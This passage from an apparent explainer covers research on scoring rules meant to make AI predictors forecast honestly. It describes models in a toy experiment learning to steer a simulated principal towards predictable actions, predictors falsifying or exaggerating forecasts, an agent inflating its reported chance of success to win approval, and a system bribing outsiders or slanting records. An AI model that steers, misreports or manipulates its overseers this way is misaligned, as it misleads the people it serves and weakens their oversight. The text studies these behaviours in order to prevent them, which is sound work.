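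2. *No forecast looks better than the truth about the best action.* Suppose one did. The principal would then choose some action because of such a forecast, say one from Y, and that forecast would be false. X could forecast the same action honestly. She would still go by Y's more favourable forecast and take the action, and X would beat Y. But X can't expect more than zero in equilibrium.
3. *Nobody makes the best action look worse than it is.* Suppose Y did. X could forecast that action honestly, and by step 2 no other forecast would look better. The principal would take the action and X would again beat Y.
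4. *Both are honest about the best action.* The remaining possibility is a false forecast that makes the action look exactly as good as it is. The principal would take the action, and an honest rival would win.

Honesty about everything is always an equilibrium, because a predictor can at best tie with an honest rival. Hudson proves that no symmetric rule of a different form can do this for every principal with consistent preferences. So developers who want honest conditional predictions can't expect the right incentives to arise by accident.

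### Disagreement and unused plans

Believing the more optimistic forecast ensures that the principal tests the claim. If she believed the more pessimistic one, X could falsely predict that plan A would be a disaster, and she would never try it, so X would lose nothing by lying.

The principal may be reluctant to ignore half of the advice whenever her predictors disagree. Hudson proves that she can average two predictors' forecasts instead, provided her preferences meet a standard condition that holds for anyone who maximises expected utility. Averaging can fail with more predictors. If three out of four wrongly say that plan A is certain to fail, the fourth can raise A's average to at most 25 by predicting certain success. It can lower plan B's average only to 37.5 by predicting total failure. The principal therefore takes plan B, and the fourth predictor can't show that the others were wrong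 about plan A. In the preprint, Hudson fixes this by having the principal occasionally leave one predictor out of the average at random.

The theorem guarantees honesty only about the action the principal takes. A predictor has no reason to lie about the other actions, but no strict reason to be accurate about them either. Large errors are still risky. Suppose Y says that plan B will certainly bring nothing, when it will certainly bring 50. X can claim that B has a 21% chance of bringing 100 and otherwise brings 50. This makes B look worth 60.5, slightly better than plan A, so the principal takes it. X then outscores Y by about 1.9 points, because X's exaggeration is a much smaller error than Y's.

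The principal might want accurate forecasts for actions she doesn't take, for example to train another AI system on them. She can get them by choosing at random among only the actions she would be willing to take if she knew the truth. Hudson proves that, if her choice probabilities respond sensibly to the forecasts, both predictors must be honest about every action that has some chance of being chosen. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires her to risk the plan that would bankrupt the company. She could also strictly reward honesty about all actions by always taking an action on which the predictors disagree, but then the slightest noise in the forecasts would make her choice almost random.

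Long lists of actions are manageable. A forecast for "the Italian restaurant" leaves the meal open, so it might still influence what a diner orders. To avoid this, she would have to describe her options in more detail, which makes the list longer. Hudson shows that she can split a long list in half, ask what would happen if she continued the search within each half, keep the better half and repeat, which takes about 20 rounds for a million options. A quicker way is to ask a system which option she will eventually choose, then compare that option with all the rest at once.

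### A toy experiment

Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the context. A randomly generated neural network set the probability of each outcome after each action. A simulated principal with random preferences chose among the actions and was more likely to choose those that looked better according to the forecasts.

Hudson trained the models to predict outcomes under a logarithmic score. He deliberately let the training algorithm account for how a forecast changed the principal's choice, so a model could learn to improve its score by steering her. Some models were trained with no protection against this steering. Others were trained on the joint score, either against an exact copy of themselves or against a slightly different version made by randomly switching off parts of the network.

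Without protection, the models became the most accurate about whichever action the principal took, because they steered her towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose, then fell sharply, and her utility levelled off early. With either form of the joint score, accuracy across all actions kept improving and her utility ended up higher.

A second experiment began with models that had already learned to steer the principal. Training against an exact copy reduced steering about as much as removing the incentive did. Training against a slightly different version reduced it faster and further than removing the incentive, though the advantage over the exact copy was not statistically significant. The main results also held when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, or added more predictors.

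This test is fair to the incentive, but it makes the principal's task easy by using a formula in her place. The formula calculated the expected utility of every forecast without error, so nobody had to read a forecast and decide whether it was good. The models also could affect the principal only through their predictions.

### Predictors that know different things

The proof assumes that X and Y have the same beliefs. Suppose instead that X knows the truth about both plans. Y thinks plan A has a 40% chance of success and has no idea what plan B will bring, so it assigns a probability of one third to each of 0, 50 and 100. If X is honest, the principal takes plan A and X beats Y by 0.08. If X also says 40% for plan A, she takes plan B, which looks worth 50. X predicted that result perfectly and scores 1, while Y scores a third, so X wins by about 0.67. The joint score removes the advantage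 of predictable actions but leaves X preferring actions that Y understands poorly.

Two copies of the same model would have the same knowledge. However, a model that expects its copy to make the same forecast will expect a score of zero whatever it forecasts, so it has no reason to be honest. Hudson's remedy needs a model that treats its copy's forecast as fixed. Training can treat it as fixed by holding one forecast constant while adjusting the other, as in the toy experiment, but a model that reasons about its own situation may not.

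Letting the predictors see one another's forecasts and revise their own might also help. Hudson conjectures that some joint rule would make them converge on the beliefs they would hold if they pooled everything they knew. But a predictor might bluff in an early round so that its rival makes a larger mistake later. Hudson has become sceptical that any rule can reward honesty from the start when each predictor has private information. Two equally capable models might know nearly the same things, which would leave less to gain from manipulation, but a small advantage could be enough for a very capable model.

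The predictors must also have no way to influence events except through their predictions. If everyone expects one candidate to win an election, a predictor could bribe that candidate to withdraw and then forecast a win for the opponent. It would be right and its rival wrong, so their scores would not cancel. Hudson accepts this and relies on the default that a predictive model can only predict. An adviser that also carries out the plan can do more than predict, so it doesn't meet this condition.

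The joint score doesn't keep the record of what happened accurate either, because it rewards X and Y for predicting the outcome that the principal records. If both correctly predict that the adviser will slant the figures for plan C, the winning forecast describes the slanted figures. The principal reads an honest prediction of what she will see and chooses plan C. Hudson treats this as a separate problem, to be solved by extracting the model's information about the reality behind the observations it predicts.

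### Judging outcomes or distributions

Oesterheld questioned whether joint scoring makes the principal's task any easier. Under the share rule she values only the outcome that occurs, but to choose from predictions she has to compare whole probability distributions, which seems to involve valuing every outcome that might occur. If there are 20 yes-or-no facts to predict, each plan's forecast contains over a million probabilities.

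Hudson acknowledges that people already struggle to compare distributions over ten or so outcomes. One suggestion is to have AI systems debate how to group similar outcomes until the principal has only a few groups to consider. The full forecast would be fixed by then, so the debaters could choose what to emphasise but couldn't invent facts about it. They could still mislead her if one debater put a bankruptcy in the same group as a poor quarter and its opponent didn't object.

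Oesterheld also thinks that judging distributions increases the incentive to deceive. A system could look for actions whose distributions seem attractive compared with the others, and could exploit people's systematic mistakes about risk. The conditions of Hudson's theorem weaken this objection, because the predictors' scores cancel out no matter which action the principal takes. The objection is stronger against a system that proposes the actions, which Hudson envisages training on the predicted results of its proposals. Such a system gains when a forecast looks good, and even honest forecasts wouldn't stop it from finding plans whose harms lie in a part of the distribution that nobody reads.

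Hudson argues that letting a person choose after seeing where each action may lead is safer than letting a utility function effectively choose for her. An AI that maximises a written function searches hard for actions that score well on it, and may find one that causes harm the function leaves out. A person comparing forecasts isn't trying to maximise any particular measure, so she is less likely to overlook the same harm.

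Oesterheld replied that the share rule allows this too. The principal can ask a single predictor for a full forecast of every action, choose by her own judgement, and only later value the outcome and reward the predictor. Oesterheld added that a predictor with no idea what she values has a strict incentive to report everything honestly, since any error might matter. This answers the argument that human choice favours joint scoring, but the predictor still has an incentive to influence her later valuation.

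### Dividing the work between two systems

In 2023, Oesterheld proposed a simpler scheme to Hudson, in which an adviser is rewarded with a share of the utility from its recommendation and a separate forecaster is rewarded for accuracy. Once the adviser has recommended plan A, the forecaster does best by honestly reporting that the plan has a 60% chance of success. The principal gets the best action and an honest forecast of its results, which is essentially what the joint score gives her. This holds even if the two systems have different beliefs, a case in which the joint score can fail.

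The arrangement works only if the principal follows the recommendation regardless of the forecast. If she would switch to plan B after a pessimistic forecast for plan A, and would reward a forecast of B instead, the forecaster again has a reason to make A look bad. Oesterheld notes a similar problem if the adviser sees the forecast before making a recommendation, since the forecaster could then mislead the adviser.

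Oesterheld's proposal relies on a later report of the principal's utility, and the adviser gains by inflating it. The joint score requires predictors with the same beliefs and a principal who can read their forecasts. Which risk is smaller depends on the task. A later report seems safer for a purchase whose value is plain once it arrives, because the principal doesn't have to read a million probabilities. If the adviser itself will carry out the plan and describe the results, competing predictions have the advantage that no one is rewarded for a favourable verdict, although scoring them still requires an independent record of the outcome.

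Oesterheld concedes one clear advantage of joint scoring, which came out of a discussion with Treutlein. Joint scoring works even when the principal's preferences don't amount to maximising expected utility. Suppose she wants the highest average result but rejects any plan with more than a 30% chance of bringing nothing. She therefore rejects plan A, which fails 40% of the time, and takes plan B. No fixed value for failure reproduces this rule in every choice, because expected utility falls gradually as the chance of failure rises, while her rule changes abruptly at 30%. An adviser rewarded in proportion to utility can't follow such a rule. Under joint scoring, X and Y only have to forecast the outcomes, so she can apply whatever consistent ranking she likes.

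Oesterheld doesn't consider this very important, because he finds maximising expected utility by far the more plausible aim. This matters more for a company or government whose rules forbid certain risks outright. Hudson also values the probabilities, which the principal may need for other decisions, but Oesterheld's forecaster supplies those for the recommended action.

### A predictor that wants approval

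These designs all assume that a predictor cares only about its score, but an AI agent that asks for permission to act may also want the permission. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* studies an agent that reports its chance of success, receives a score for accuracy, and gets approval if the reported chance is high enough. The principal's best approval rule gives some agents an incentive to misreport, but she can still approve the right agents by setting the threshold above the probability she actually requires.

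Suppose success would bring the principal 100, failure would bring 0, and refusing the action would leave her with plan B, worth 50. She then wants to approve any action with more than a 50% chance of success. Under a version of Brier's score, an agent that reports a chance of r when the true chance is p loses (r − p)² on average. If approval is worth 0.09 to the agent in the same units, it will exaggerate by up to 0.3 to get it. If she sets the bar at 50%, actions with a chance of success as low as 20% will pass. If she sets it at 80%, only agents whose true chance is above 50% will find it worthwhile to report at least 80%. The paper calls this bar the *reserve*.

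The principal makes the right decision each time, but she no longer learns the probability. A report of 80% could come from an agent with any chance between 50% and 80%. The method also fails when approval is worth too much to the agent. In this example, even claiming certain success would lower the expected score of an agent with a 50% chance by only 0.25. If approval is worth more than that, no threshold is high enough to exclude every agent whose chance is below 50%.

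The approval rule can rise gradually from refusal to approval instead of jumping at a single point, provided it rises steeply enough near the reserve. If it is a little too gradual, the loss is small because it shrinks with the cube of the shortfall in steepness, so halving the shortfall cuts the loss to about an eighth.

This approach needs only one predictor, but the principal must assign utilities to success, failure and refusal in advance to work out her break-even probability. For a single yes-or-no decision, that is much easier than writing a full utility function. She must also know how much the agent values approval. If approval is really worth 0.16 to agents, they will exaggerate by up to 0.4, and actions with a 40% chance of success will pass the 80% bar. With an AI system, the value of approval may be hard to measure, and it may be highest for plans like C that would give the system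 control of the records.
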